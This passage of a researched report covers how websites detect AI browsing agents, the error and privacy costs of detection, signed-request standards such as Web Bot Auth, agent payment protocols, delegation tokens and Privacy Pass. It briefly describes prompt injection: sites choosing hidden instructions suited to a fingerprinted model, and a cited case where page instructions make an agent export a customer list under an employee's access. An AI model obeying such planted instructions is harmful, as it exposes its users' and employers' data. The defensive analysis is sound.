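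Shared infrastructure can also hide differences between agents. Kang and colleagues tested Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents that had almost identical connections. Their classifier never identified Gemini from its encryption set-up or request headers, but it told the three agents apart perfectly by their behaviour.

Lugoloobi and colleagues tried to identify the model underlying an agent product. They ran 14 models in the same agent software on research tasks on Wikipedia and shopping tasks on Amazon, recording only what each agent did on the page and when. Their classifier's average F1 was about 0.75, while random guessing would have been right about 7% of the time. Results for individual models ranged from 45% to 96%, depending partly on the task.

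Timing was the strongest clue to which model an agent used. This is compatible with Choudhary and colleagues' finding that pauses for reasoning were not needed to detect agents. The software operating the browser may be enough to show that a visitor is an agent, but models that use the same software still differ in how long they take to act.

The method depends heavily on the agent program used in training. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained the classifier on one program and tested it on another, its accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing. Training on both programs raised its F1 score to between 0.74 and 0.81. The classifier also needed a long visit. It scored 0.27 after 10 recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100.

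The classifier also performed poorly on models that weren't in its training data. A classifier with a fixed list of labels has to assign one of them to every visitor, so the team tested whether it could instead flag a model as unfamiliar. It usually did only slightly better than chance. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when it was on the list, but when it was left off, the classifier flagged it less reliably than chance on three of the four sets of tasks.

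A site could use such identification to apply different rules to different agents, but a malicious site could also use it against the agent's user. Language models have different weaknesses, so a site that knows which model an agent uses can choose hidden instructions likely to work on it, or serve pages that make it use more computing time at the user's expense. The page can look normal to everyone else, which would make the attack hard to discover.

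Identifying a visitor from its browser and behaviour is a statistical guess, even when the guess is correct. An operator that wants sites to recognise its agent reliably can sign the agent's requests.

### What the samples can't show

In every study that compared agents with people, the researchers could tell them apart almost perfectly with the right training data. They mostly tested agents as supplied, and in Fayolle and colleagues' tests, the concealment features that some tools offer often made those tools easier to recognise. These results show that typical agents of early 2026 left recognisable traces, but not how often a detector on a busy website would be wrong.

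One reason is that the studies tested few people. If a detector makes no errors on *n* independent people, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Kang and colleagues had 30 participants, so their detector's perfect behavioural score is compatible with wrongly flagging about 10% of human visits. Xu and Li's 24 human test visits came from only four people. Showing that a detector wrongly flags no more than 1% of people would take about 300 participants without a mistake.

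The human visits also varied too little. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria recruited only undergraduates. Kang and colleagues had all 30 participants use the research team's laptop to protect their privacy, so a classifier could partly learn to recognise that laptop instead of people in general. When the researchers removed features that might reveal where a visit came from, the F1 for recognising people from their encrypted connections fell from 0.97 to 0.84. Fayolle and colleagues' 40 human visits came from two Linux computers, which are a poor sample of those a shop's customers use.

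FP-Agent's behavioural classifier performed much worse on tasks it had not been trained on. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two of the three tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 fell from above 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser evidence raised F1 to between 0.93 and 0.97, but some of that improvement may have come from recognising familiar machines, because the same students and test computers appeared in both training and testing.

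Kang and colleagues' perfect score may also be partly due to their test pages. Four of the six agents skipped the last task in all 30 runs, and the features included which pages a visitor had opened, so skipping the task may have made those agents easier to detect. Real shops don't set a fixed route for visitors.

Agents also change quickly, and the near-perfect scores from May cover only the agents tested, as they were at the time. Several of the tools in Fayolle and colleagues' study changed noticeably during the four-month experiment. None of the five teams tested Muse, which by October was sending most of the agent requests that HUMAN Security observed. In November, *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) reported that FP-Agent's released classifier had labelled an agent built to imitate people as human in all 30 test sessions.

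Live traffic also lacks the labels that make laboratory results easy to check. Fayolle and colleagues recorded uninvited visitors to their test sites for four months and found no clear match with the agents they had studied, possibly because agents had no reason to visit those sites. Agents would have a reason to visit a real shop's website, but the owner would have no independent record of which visits came from agents.

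### When the detector is right and the answer is wrong

Even a good detector can flag many legitimate visitors when bots make up a small share of a shop's traffic. Suppose a shop receives 1,000,000 sessions, of which 20,000 come from unwanted bots, and its detector flags 95% of the bot sessions and 1% of the rest. It will flag 19,000 bot sessions and 9,800 legitimate ones, so about 34% of the flagged sessions will be legitimate. The shop may accept this if those visitors only have to solve a quick CAPTCHA.

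Now suppose that 50,000 of the legitimate sessions come from agents acting for customers, and that the detector flags 90% of them because the agents are software.

| Visitor | Sessions | Share flagged | Sessions flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unwanted bots | 20,000 | 95% | 19,000 |
| Customers' agents | 50,000 | 90% | 45,000 |
| People | 930,000 | 1% | 9,300 |

The detector still catches the same share of unwanted bots and wrongly flags the same share of people. Its flags are now a more reliable sign of software, since 87% of flagged sessions are software, up from 66%. But the shop wanted to know which visitors to turn away, and 54,300 of the 73,300 sessions it now flags, about 74%, are legitimate.

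Changing the threshold wouldn't separate agents from unwanted bots, because both score as software. A higher threshold would let more of both through.

The share of flagged sessions that are legitimate depends on how common agents are. If agents made up 0.5% of sessions instead of 5%, that share would be about 43%, and at 2% it would be about 59%. No one has a reliable general figure for how common agents are. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for how sites and agents could agree on access and payment, notes that published figures for bot traffic count different things and don't separate out AI agents.

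A separate label for agents would help. If the detector recognised all 45,000 flagged agents and the shop handled them separately, about a third of the remaining flags would be legitimate visitors, much as before. But with the 13% error rate of Xu and Li's weaker classifiers, the detector would mislabel roughly 2,600 of the 20,000 unwanted bots as agents, giving them whatever access agents get.

The label also would not distinguish a customer from a scalper who uses the same agent, so the shop would still have to look at the orders.

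### The privacy cost

To catch 19,000 bots in this example, the detector has to monitor all one million sessions, including 930,000 by people. Behavioural detection records how each visitor uses the page, while a CAPTCHA needs to record little besides the visitor's answer.

Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* argues that one-time checks lack context, and that passing one shouldn't give a visitor unlimited access. The security argument is sound, but acting on it means monitoring people after they pass. CyberInsider calls Precursor "a significant expansion of client-side monitoring" because it adds a script to every HTML page on participating sites.

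According to Verdict, Cloudflare says it designed Precursor with privacy in mind, and the system doesn't record which keys a visitor presses. That protects passwords and messages, but some privacy risk remains. Kang and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that researchers have long used typing rhythm and pointer movement to recognise individuals.

That review also describes a study by Crichton and colleagues, who examined the browsing behaviour of 150,000 users over two years and found that a person lost between 78% and 85% of their anonymity within the first minute of a new session. Combining behaviour with browser fingerprints identified people more accurately than either alone, with an F1 of 0.869 across 100,000 users. The combination that works best for recognising agents is therefore also effective for tracking customers.

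Clearing cookies doesn't prevent tracking by fingerprint, since a fingerprint doesn't depend on anything stored in the browser. How much privacy visitors lose depends on whether the security company keeps the records, links them between websites or uses them for anything besides detecting bots. A script that computes a score and discards the underlying data is much less intrusive than one that builds a lasting profile, but visitors can't easily tell which kind a site uses.

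### People who use assistive technology

Detectors may also make more mistakes about people with disabilities. Someone who uses a screen reader, a keyboard without a mouse, voice control or a switch device may type, scroll and point very differently from the people in a detector's training data. Choudhary and colleagues' human examples all came from people solving CAPTCHAs with a mouse. They checked that the difference between the humans' and agents' tasks didn't explain their results on agents, but that check doesn't show how the classifiers would label a person who never uses a mouse.

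None of the five studies reports an error rate for users of assistive technology, and a low overall rate can hide a high rate in a small group. Suppose that 10,000 of the 930,000 people in the example use assistive technology, and the detector wrongly flags 30% of them. The overall error rate for people could still be 1% if the detector wrongly flagged about 0.7% of everyone else. The shop's statistics would look the same, but 3,000 visits by disabled customers would end in a block or a challenge. For a blind customer, the challenge might be one of the audio puzzles that people often fail.

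Some agents also read pages through the accessibility tree, a text description of buttons, links and other elements that browsers provide for screen readers. The studies didn't compare these agents with screen-reader users, so it is unknown whether this makes the two look alike to a detector.

Site owners could measure the problem by testing a detector on assistive-technology users and reporting its error rate for them separately. Making allowances for these users during ordinary visits is harder, because the detector would first have to recognise them. *Broken Access* (2026), a study of how people log in with screen readers, confirmed that a website can detect ChromeVox, a screen reader that runs as a browser extension. The study treats this as a security threat because attackers could use it to single out blind people. A shop that used the same method to avoid blocking blind customers would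 be collecting information about their disability, probably without their knowledge.

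## Signed requests that identify an agent's operator

An agent's operator can identify it by attaching a digital signature to each request, which the site can check before serving the page. The site then doesn't have to study the agent's typing and scrolling. The main scheme for this is Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard that engineers at Cloudflare and Google are writing.

### Operator, user, permission and intent

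Suppose a company called Acme operates the agent that is buying the running shoes. Identification means establishing that a request came from Acme's agent. To authenticate the user, the shop must also establish which of Acme's customers the agent is working for. Authorisation includes whether the customer allowed the agent to spend €100 and whether the shop allows agents to place orders. Even if the purchase is permitted, the shop may not know whether the customer intends to wear the shoes or resell them at a markup.

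Web Bot Auth covers only identification. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, has a working group on it. The group's charter, on the page *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, excludes authenticating the user, defining a vocabulary for what bots intend to do and tracking bots' reputations.

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) advises public services and businesses to check the operator's signature and the customer's permission separately. It also recommends limits on what the agent can do, such as a spending cap or a fresh confirmation from the customer before anything irreversible. Those limits still protect the business when an agent's request is unsigned.

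### How signing works

A digital signature uses a pair of keys, long numbers that a program generates together. The owner signs with the private key and keeps it secret. Anyone can check the signatures with the public key, which is safe to publish because nobody has a practical way to work out the private key from it.

The owner signs a message *m* by computing a signature *s* = Sign(private key, *m*). The recipient computes Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if *s* was made with the matching private key and *m* has not changed since it was signed.

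With Web Bot Auth, Acme publishes its public key in a key directory, a file at a fixed address on its web domain. Its agent signs parts of each request, adds an expiry time and names the directory. When the shop first receives such a request, it fetches the directory, stores the key and checks the signature. It can check later requests with the stored key. If the signature is valid, the shop applies its policy for Acme, which might be to serve the page, limit the number of requests or refuse them.

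Older ways of identifying a bot are less reliable. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) points out that anyone can copy a user-agent string, and that lists of internet addresses go out of date because cloud providers share and reassign them. Acme could instead agree on a secret password with each site, but *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes this as impractical beyond a few partners. Meunier and Major's protocol requires no earlier contact between Acme and the shop.

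### One request, field by field

A simplified request for the shoes might look like this:

```
GET /running-shoes/size-42
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig="acme.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "@path" "signature-agent");
    created=1796472000; expires=1796472060;
    keyid="ba3e64"; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:abc123:
```

The label "sig" links the three signature fields.

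| Part of the request | Meaning |
|---|---|
| GET and Host | The agent wants the page for size 42 from shop.example |
| Signature-Agent | Acme's key directory is on acme.example |
| "@authority", "@path", "signature-agent" | The signature covers the shop's domain, the page and the directory's address |
| created, expires | Acme's agent signed at noon UTC on 5 December 2026, and the signature lasts one minute (both times are in seconds since the start of 1970) |
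| keyid | A code computed from the public key, with which the shop picks the right key from the directory |
| tag | The signature is for Web Bot Auth and not some other purpose |
| Signature | The signature itself |

To check the signature, the shop combines the domain, path and directory address from the request it received with the times, key code and tag, then tests the signature against the resulting text. The test fails if someone changed the requested page or the expiry time on the way.

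Meunier and Major advise sites to distinguish three results. A request is verified if the signature and key pass every check, invalid if any check fails, and unverified if the shop can't decide, for example because Acme's directory is offline. They recommend treating an unverified request as one more piece of evidence for the site's existing bot controls, since an outage at Acme doesn't mean its agent is fake.

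The operator chooses how much of the request to sign, but the draft requires at least the directory's address and either the shop's domain or the page's full address. If the signature covers only the domain, anyone who obtains a copy can reuse it on any page of that shop until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. Cloudflare, which doesn't check for reused signatures, suggests about a minute, according to Rijo.

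A signature also doesn't cover the body of the request unless the agent adds and signs a digest, a short code computed from the body. In an order, the body usually contains details such as the size, quantity and delivery address. Without a signed digest, the shop could receive a validly signed order with no proof that these details are the ones the agent sent.

### Copied names, stolen keys and bad customers

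Signing is most useful against impersonation. A scraper can copy Acme's user-agent string, but it can't sign as Acme without Acme's private key. The shop can safely treat an unsigned request that claims to come from Acme as fake only if it knows that Acme signs every request. According to Rijo, Google calls its use of the protocol experimental and signs only some of its agent's requests, so an unsigned request that claims to come from Google-Agent may be genuine.

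The shop must also record where it found each key. At a working group meeting in November 2025, Jonathan Hoyland warned that anyone can publish someone else's public key at their own address, according to minutes from the IETF (2025). Storing keys without their addresses can cause a related mistake. Suppose the shop has already stored a scraper's key this way. The scraper then sends a request that names Acme's directory but signs it with its own key. The shop finds the key in its store, accepts the signature and attributes the request to Acme. Acme cannot notice, because the shop never fetched its directory. Meunier and Major prevent this by requiring sites to look up the address and the key as a pair.

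A valid signature proves that someone with a key from a particular address signed the request, but not which company controls that address. A fraudster can register acme-shopping.example, publish a key there and send valid signatures, so the shop has to know from some other source that the real Acme uses acme.example.

A thief who steals Acme's private key can sign requests as Acme. The protocol has no way to cancel a key immediately, so Acme can only remove it from its directory and wait for sites to fetch the new version. In Meunier and Major's example directory, sites may store the keys for a day. If the shop fetched the directory at 9:00 on Monday and Acme removed the stolen key ten minutes later, the shop could keep accepting the thief's requests until 9:00 on Tuesday.

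Signatures also do little about abuse by Acme's customers. A scalper who tells Acme's agent to buy fifty pairs of limited-edition trainers gets the same signature as someone buying one pair of running shoes. The shop can complain to Acme or restrict its agent, but a restriction would affect every customer who uses the agent. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare has begun to address this with a Hashed User ID, a code that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent.

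### A standard behind schedule

Cloudflare published the proposal in May 2025, and the IETF approved the working group's charter that October. The charter set a deadline of April 2026 for two specifications, one for the signing method and one for conveying more information about a bot, and a deadline of August 2026 for operational guidance. The working group delivered none of the three on time. It adopted its first document, Meunier and Major's protocol draft, on 1 September 2026. At that point the draft had not gone to the steering group that approves IETF standards, and the working group's page listed no document for any of the deadlines.

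The group had disagreed about its purpose from the start. In November 2025, Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell asked it to define the problem before choosing a solution, and the chairs dropped the detailed presentations to discuss that. David Schinazi, one of the chairs, acknowledged that many people in the room disagreed with the charter the IETF had approved less than two weeks earlier. Campbell also suggested mutual TLS, in which the bot proves its identity when it opens an encrypted connection, as a method that would use fewer resources. Meunier and Major chose to sign individual requests partly because the signature then stays with a request as it passes through intermediaries such as Cloudflare.

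By July 2026 the group had a competing proposal, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026). The proposed system would let sites separate wanted from unwanted bots, and limit how many requests bots make, without linking a request to a specific sender. The agenda for that month's meeting gave this proposal and the signature draft 40 minutes each (IETF, 2026).

The working group has adopted the signature draft, but it is not yet a standard. The draft expires in March 2027 unless the group replaces it, and it can change at any time before approval. Some changes have already affected working systems. The September version, for example, requires an agent to include the address of its key directory, which was optional in earlier versions.

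Work on giving sites additional information about bots is at an earlier stage. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose that each operator publish a "signature agent card", a file describing its agent. The card can include a contact address, the agent's purpose, how many requests to expect, and whether a user triggers them or the software crawls on its own. It can also include the name site owners should use for the agent in robots.txt. Amazon lacked such a name when it wanted to keep out Muse. An operator would still have to choose to publish a name and obey the rules listed under it.

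The same draft describes a registry, which is a list of addresses where sites can find cards. Anyone could publish a registry, and a site could choose which to use. In the June 2026 version, almost every field on the card is optional, the format for controlling an agent's request rate is undecided, and most of the privacy section is missing. The working group hadn't adopted this draft by early September.

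Other parts of the IETF are considering how to identify AI agents. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) describes this as a recurring theme at the organisation's November meeting in San Francisco. It came up in groups on login permissions and on the identity of software services, and in a session on tracing delegation. Flanagan asks why anyone wants to identify agents, and what doing so means for the people they act for.

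### Who signs and who checks

Companies began using Web Bot Auth long before the working group adopted a document. Cloudflare made signatures part of its verified bots programme on 1 July 2025, the same day it began testing a system for charging crawlers. Rijo notes that the two are connected because a site can't charge a crawler without knowing whose it is.

In August 2025 Cloudflare added a category for "signed agents". An agent qualifies if end users generally direct it, if the agent or the remote browser it uses signs its requests, and if it complies with Cloudflare's policy. The first group was OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, the open-source agent Goose, and two companies that rent out remote browsers, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Operators apply through a form, and Cloudflare lists the accepted agents and their traffic patterns in a public directory.

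Signed agents differ from verified bots in who directs them. Lee explains that Cloudflare's remote browser can't be a verified bot because its many users decide what it does. A Cloudflare service that uses this browser to scan web addresses can be a verified bot, because Cloudflare directs it and gives it a separate signature.

Other large companies have adopted parts of the system. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, signs its browser traffic, and Vercel, Shopify and Stytch have released support for the protocol, according to Rijo. All AgentCore customers share one key, although Amazon plans to give them separate ones. Until then, a shop that blocks the key because of one abusive AgentCore customer also blocks all the others.

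When an agent rents a browser from another company, the agent and the browser company can both sign the same request. The website can then see that the browser company forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature. Meunier and Major caution that this is not evidence that the agent authorised the browser company to act for it.

Cloudflare checks signatures for all the sites on its network. A site can also check them itself, but most sites that use the protocol leave this to a company that handles their traffic. Google, which employs one of the draft's two authors, advises sites to keep relying mainly on internet addresses and the domain names registered for them, and to use signatures as a supplement.

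Figures on the adoption of signing are scarce. The closest available is Arkose Labs' finding that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions had no verified identity disclosure. If that is typical, at most one session in forty carried a signature the site could check. Many of those sessions may have come from local agents in customers' own browsers, so the signed share could be higher for cloud-hosted agents. A list of companies that support signing therefore gives a poor idea of how often a shop will receive a signed request.

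### What Visa and Mastercard add

Payment companies have used the same method to give shops evidence about a purchase. Cloudflare worked with Visa and Mastercard in October 2025 to build Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay on Web Bot Auth, according to Rijo. Mastercard and the bank Rabobank later completed the first card payment by an AI agent in the Netherlands.

Visa's protocol uses the same signature fields but replaces the Web Bot Auth tag with one that indicates whether the agent is browsing or paying. A shop can let a signed agent read product pages freely and apply stricter checks when it tries to pay. Each signature also includes a nonce, a random value that the shop should accept only once. Rejecting reused nonces matters more for payments than for reading pages, because someone who resends a copied request could otherwise cause a second charge.

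The agent can send the shop two further sets of signed data under Visa's protocol. One helps the shop recognise an existing customer, for instance by a partly hidden email address. The other contains payment details, or a code the shop can use to check that it receives the right card details. The nonce ties both sets to the signed request, so an attacker can't attach them to a different request.

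Mastercard's main addition is a token that replaces the customer's card number. Mastercard registers the agent first, and the token works only for that agent and within the permission the customer has given. A token copied from the shop's records is much less useful to a thief than a card number.

In the running shoes example, these systems could give the shop good evidence that a registered agent is paying with a card its customer has let it use. They give weaker evidence that the customer wanted this particular pair. If the agent misreads the instruction and orders size 24, the signature and the payment token will still be valid. A scalper with a working card can also meet the requirements.

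### Knowing the operator and judging the visit

Critics argue that sites are asking for the wrong information. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, accepts that the new identity systems will let a site know who is making a request, but says they won't let it know whether to allow the request. Alissa Cooper made a similar point at the November 2025 meeting, calling a bot's identity a poor proxy for its reputation or good behaviour.

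Meunier and Major don't dispute this, and describe their aim as continuity, meaning that a site can tell it is dealing with the same party as before. A shop could record that Acme's agent made 10,000 requests last month, placed 300 orders and caused two chargebacks, and set its limits accordingly. Without a reliable name for the agent, the shop would have to start a new record whenever the agent's address changed.

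But this record is an average over many customers with different aims, so a shop can learn little from it about whether a particular order is honest. The shop can still learn a good deal about the operator, such as whether it responds to complaints and stops abusive accounts. A shop deciding whether to let agents buy at all may care more about the operator than about any one customer.

Meunier and Major also allow an agent to state its purpose in a separate, signed field. The signature would show that nobody had altered the statement, but the statement could still be false. The statement would be useful mainly afterwards, when the shop could compare it with what the agent did.

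At the same meeting, John Levine compared the problem to spam. Email providers also judge senders partly by their reputation, and he noted that the system is still imperfect after three decades.

### Who keeps the lists

A signature is useful to a shop only if the shop has decided how to treat the operator it identifies. Few shops will investigate hundreds of operators themselves, so most are likely to rely on a list from a company such as Cloudflare. Cloudflare wrote the original proposal for these signatures, checks them for the sites on its network, decides which agents to include in its directory, and sells the controls that sites use to block agents. An agent that Cloudflare rejects could lose access to a large part of the web at once.

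The working group has known about this risk from the beginning. An early *DRAFT Charter* warned against new "choke points" around the identity of bots, and the approved version says the group should take care to avoid "architectural bottlenecks". In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture*, an earlier version of the protocol, Meunier and Major (2026) acknowledged that a public list of agents raises the problem of who controls entry to it. Mark Nottingham, who presented the original case for the work, accepted in November 2025 that bots might become more centralised as some of them built up reputations.

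The protocol itself doesn't require operators to get anyone's approval. Acme can publish a key, and a shop can check it without consulting Cloudflare. If several organisations publish registries, a shop can choose between them or combine them. Sites that depend on a single security company already accept its judgement about which visitors are suspicious. A signature at least gives a rejected operator a stable identity to use when appealing or applying elsewhere.

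Even with an open protocol, the market can still become concentrated if many sites keep their security company's default settings and use only that company's list. The charter requires the group to discuss effects on the openness of the web in its operational guidance, which was due in August. Card networks are also gatekeepers, since an agent can pay through Visa's or Mastercard's scheme only if the network accepts it.

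### Small and open-source agents

Generating a key pair is free, and hosting a key directory takes little more than a domain and a web server, so small operators can sign requests without much technical difficulty. But a new operator has no track record, and a shop that admits only well-known operators will refuse it even if its signature is valid. Cooper expected commercial companies to cope and urged the group to concentrate on independent bots with fewer resources. Daniel Gillmor feared that the system would only give well-resourced providers preferential access, while sites and unwanted bots kept fighting as before.

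Signing is also a problem for local open-source agents, because an agent needs a private key to sign and anyone can inspect software that runs on their own computer. If Goose's developers included one private key in every copy, a scraper could extract it and sign as Goose. If every user generated a key instead, each key would start with no reputation and could let sites track its user. For this reason, Meunier and Major warn against keys that belong to an identifiable individual.

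The developers could protect the key by keeping it on a server that signs requests for users. The agent would then depend on a central service that could refuse to sign and might learn which sites people visit. Goose was in Cloudflare's first group, which shows that an open-source project can take part, but not what happens when thousands of people run modified copies of the software.

Services that host key directories may spare small operators some maintenance, but the host could become another company they depend on. Singh (2026) offers a draft, *Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth*, as a contribution to the group's operational guidance.

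### A label that makes blocking easier

A site that can recognise Acme's agent with certainty can also reliably block it. Rescorla and Barnes note that identifying each bot lets a site monitor it precisely and block it. Cloudflare designed its signed-agent category so that large customers could write one rule for the whole group, and that rule can either allow or block the agents.

Gillmor gave the example of a bot from Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products, checking the price a shop shows an anonymous visitor. If the bot must identify itself, the shop can block it or show it a different price. Samuel Schlesinger found the example very compelling and said that helping a site block such a bot would be a bad outcome. Rescorla wanted to preserve anonymous browsing and suggested focusing on protecting sites from bots that send too much traffic, which doesn't require identifying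 each bot.

Meunier replied to the critics that one purpose of the work is to get fair access for bots whose traffic looks different from a person's. An agent running in a data centre is already likely to be blocked, and a signature gives a willing shop a safe way to make an exception. Whether signing helps an operator therefore depends on how many shops are willing to make exceptions. An operator that expects most shops to refuse has an incentive not to sign.

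Signing is voluntary under the draft. Meunier and Major write that a missing signature is no evidence that a visitor is automated, human or trying to evade anything, and that their protocol gives sites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently. Sites can still make their own rules, and Loosemore recommends "No signature, no entry" for agents that present themselves as agents. If many sites adopted that rule, operators that wanted to be open about their agents would have to sign, but the rule would not affect agents that passed for ordinary customers.

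## Vouching for the person behind an agent

A shop that trusts Acme's signature still can't tell Acme's customers apart. Suppose 10,000 people use Acme's agent at the shop, and one of them uses it to put hundreds of pairs of limited-edition trainers into baskets without paying, so nobody else can buy them. If the shop blocks Acme, it turns away the other 9,999 customers, and if it doesn't, the trainers stay in the baskets. The shop also can't single out one person for better service, such as by giving a regular buyer a discount before checkout.

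### Four things a site might want proved

A site could ask for evidence of any of these:

- Some person is behind the agent. This is often enough for reading product pages.
- It is the same person as before. The shop needs this to enforce a ban or a limit of two pairs each, but it doesn't need a name.
- The person is a particular, named individual. A bank opening an account needs this, and a shoe shop usually doesn't until it has to post the shoes.
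- The person authorised this action. In the running shoes example, the customer allowed one order, size 42, for under €100.

Bryan Becker's November 2026 post for Cloudflare sets out a four-level scale of user identity. Authorisation is separate from identity at every level, so a shop can accept a valid permission without learning the person's name, much as it accepts a gift voucher.

### The Intermediation Principle

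Becker treats a cloud-hosted agent as an intermediary like a VPN, which passes on a user's traffic so that sites see the VPN's address instead of the user's. Sites that distrusted VPNs could block them and ask visitors to switch them off. According to Rijo, Becker argues that this stops working once most traffic comes from agents, and that sites must then decide whether to trust the intermediary without direct information about the user.

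Becker's answer is what Cloudflare calls the Intermediation Principle. Under this principle, the business relationship between a user and a site, and each party's responsibility for security, should be the same with or without an intermediary. Sites would need tools to "recognize, serve, and hold accountable" a person who comes through an agent, as they could if the person came directly. The agent and its operator would also have to be accountable, because an agent, unlike a user, can work around the clock and do many things in parallel.

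The argument depends on a forecast, but Rijo notes that the post gives no figure for current agent traffic and no date for when agents might outnumber people. HUMAN Security's data put agents at about 2% of traffic, so most shops can still refuse them without losing much business. Becker also lists 14 problems that agents cause and finds that websites bear nearly all the harm, from disputed purchases to articles read without anyone seeing an ad. Cloudflare's customers are websites, so the list reflects their side of the dispute.

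The principle of keeping the relationship unchanged also favours users. If a shop lets people look at shoes without logging in, it should let their agents look without revealing who the users are. A site that demanded a verified identity from every agent's user would ask more of them than of its other visitors.

Cloudflare announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to turn the principle into standards and take the work to the IETF. Cloudflare had not named the members when Rijo reported on the coalition on 8 November. The post deals mainly with agents hosted away from the user's device and treats local agents separately.

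### A code for one account

That week Cloudflare also gave its customers immediate access to the Hashed User ID, a code that identifies a single account behind a shared agent. A hash function turns an input, such as an account number, into a code of fixed length, and nobody has a practical way to reverse the calculation. If all the abandoned baskets come with the code 7f3a, the shop can block that code and continue to serve Acme's other customers.

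How much privacy such a code gives depends on what goes into the hash. If an operator hashed only the account number, every shop would receive the same code for a customer, and two shops could compare their records to follow that customer around. The operator can prevent this by computing

code = Hash(secret, account number, shop's domain)

so that each shop receives a different code. The secret is necessary because account numbers and email addresses are easy to guess. Without it, anyone could hash a long list of addresses and look for a match.

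A code of this kind identifies an account, not a person. The customer hoarding trainers can open a second account with Acme or go to another operator, so the code is less useful when new accounts are easy to get. A ban is more effective if Acme charges €20 a month than if it asks only for an email address. The shop also has to trust Acme to assign the codes honestly, and Acme may not want to help shops ban its paying customers.

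### Delegation and impersonation

In delegation, a user authorizes an agent to act within stated limits. Many agents work by impersonation instead. The user logs in and the agent acts with the user's access, so the site's records show only the user.

*Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026) describes an agent with an employee's access to a company's customer database. Hidden instructions on a web page trick the agent into exporting the customer list at two in the morning. The security log shows what looks like a legitimate export by the employee. Nothing in it indicates that a machine acted unattended, so the employee could have trouble proving that one did.

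Darinor cites an OpenID Foundation white paper from October 2025 which recommended that delegated authority replace impersonation. The technique is older than today's agents. OAuth is the system behind "Log in with" buttons, and since January 2020 it has had a standard called token exchange, RFC 8693, which can put two identities into one token. The agent shows a server the customer's permission and its own credentials, and the server issues a new token that might contain:

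```
{
  "sub": "customer-4821",
  "act": { "sub": "acme-agent" },
  "aud": "shop.example",
  "scope": "place-order",
  "exp": 1796472600
}
```

Here "sub" identifies the customer who delegated, and "act" identifies the agent acting for them. The token works only at this shop ("aud"), only for placing an order ("scope"), and only until ten past twelve on 5 December 2026 ("exp"). The "sub" field can hold an account number, so the token needn't contain the customer's name. The €100 limit would need another field whose meaning the shop and the issuing server had agreed on.

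If the database had required such a token, its log would have shown that the agent made the export. A token with a narrow enough scope would have prevented the export altogether, which is more useful than a better log because the list has already been exported by the time anyone reads the log.

Delegation gets harder when agents delegate to other agents. Acme's agent might hire a second agent to find discount codes. RFC 8693 can record the whole chain, but it tells sites to consider only the current agent when deciding on access. Earlier agents are listed for information only. Darinor describes this as a delegation chain that nobody enforces yet.

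Two proposals from 2026, both individual drafts and not standards, describe wider gaps. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) says that existing audit systems often record isolated events and don't consistently show who delegated to whom, what the user intended or how permissions changed. *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (2026) finds no coherent shared baseline for proving an agent's identity, delegating to it across organisations or withdrawing the permission later.

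Karp (2026), in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, considers it a design mistake for sites to forbid delegation. One practical reason is that customers who can't delegate openly can still give an agent their password. The agent then has all of the customer's access, and the site has no record that an agent is involved.

### How an anonymous credential works

The delegation token requires the customer to have an account somewhere the shop recognises. If the shop only needs to know that a person is behind the agent, an anonymous credential can prove only that. The best-established system for this is Privacy Pass, an IETF standard. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) describes its four roles. An attester checks something about the visitor, an issuer signs tokens for visitors who pass, a client (usually the browser) holds the tokens, and a site decides which issuers to trust.

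Suppose an online bookshop has known the customer for six years and acts as both attester and issuer.

1. The customer logs in to the bookshop, which checks that the account looks like a real person's.
2. The customer's browser picks a random token number and "blinds" it, meaning that it combines the number with a second random number that it keeps secret.
3. The bookshop signs the blinded number without being able to see the token number inside.
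4. The browser removes the blinding, which leaves a valid signature on the original token number.
5. The agent presents the token number and signature to the shoe shop.
6. The shoe shop checks the signature with the bookshop's public key, then records the token number so that nobody can use it again.

Privacy Pass can use a blind RSA signature for steps 2 to 4. The arithmetic uses remainders. In this example with small numbers, the bookshop's public key is the pair 33 and 3, and its private key is 7. The browser picks token number 5 and blinding number 2.

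- To blind the token number, the browser computes 5 × 2³ = 40, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 7.
- To sign it, the bookshop raises 7 to the power of its private key, which is also 7, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 28.
- The browser divides 28 by its blinding number, 2, and gets the signature, 14.
- The shoe shop computes 14³ = 2,744, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 5. This matches the token number, so the signature is valid.

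The bookshop has seen 7 and 28, and the shoe shop has seen 5 and 14. Even if the two compare records, they can't connect the pairs. A browser with token number 10 and blinding number 16 would also have sent the bookshop a 7, as would browsers with other token numbers and suitable blinding numbers. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long so that nobody can work out the private key. They also hash the token number before blinding it.

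A token makes a customer anonymous only among the people who hold tokens from the same issuer. If the bookshop gave tokens to three people that day, the shoe shop knows the visitor is one of the three. Cloudflare also cautions that a site may still link visits through internet addresses, cookies, accounts or timing. Customers give a name and delivery address at checkout anyway, so the anonymity mostly protects people who are browsing.

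### Ten visits a day

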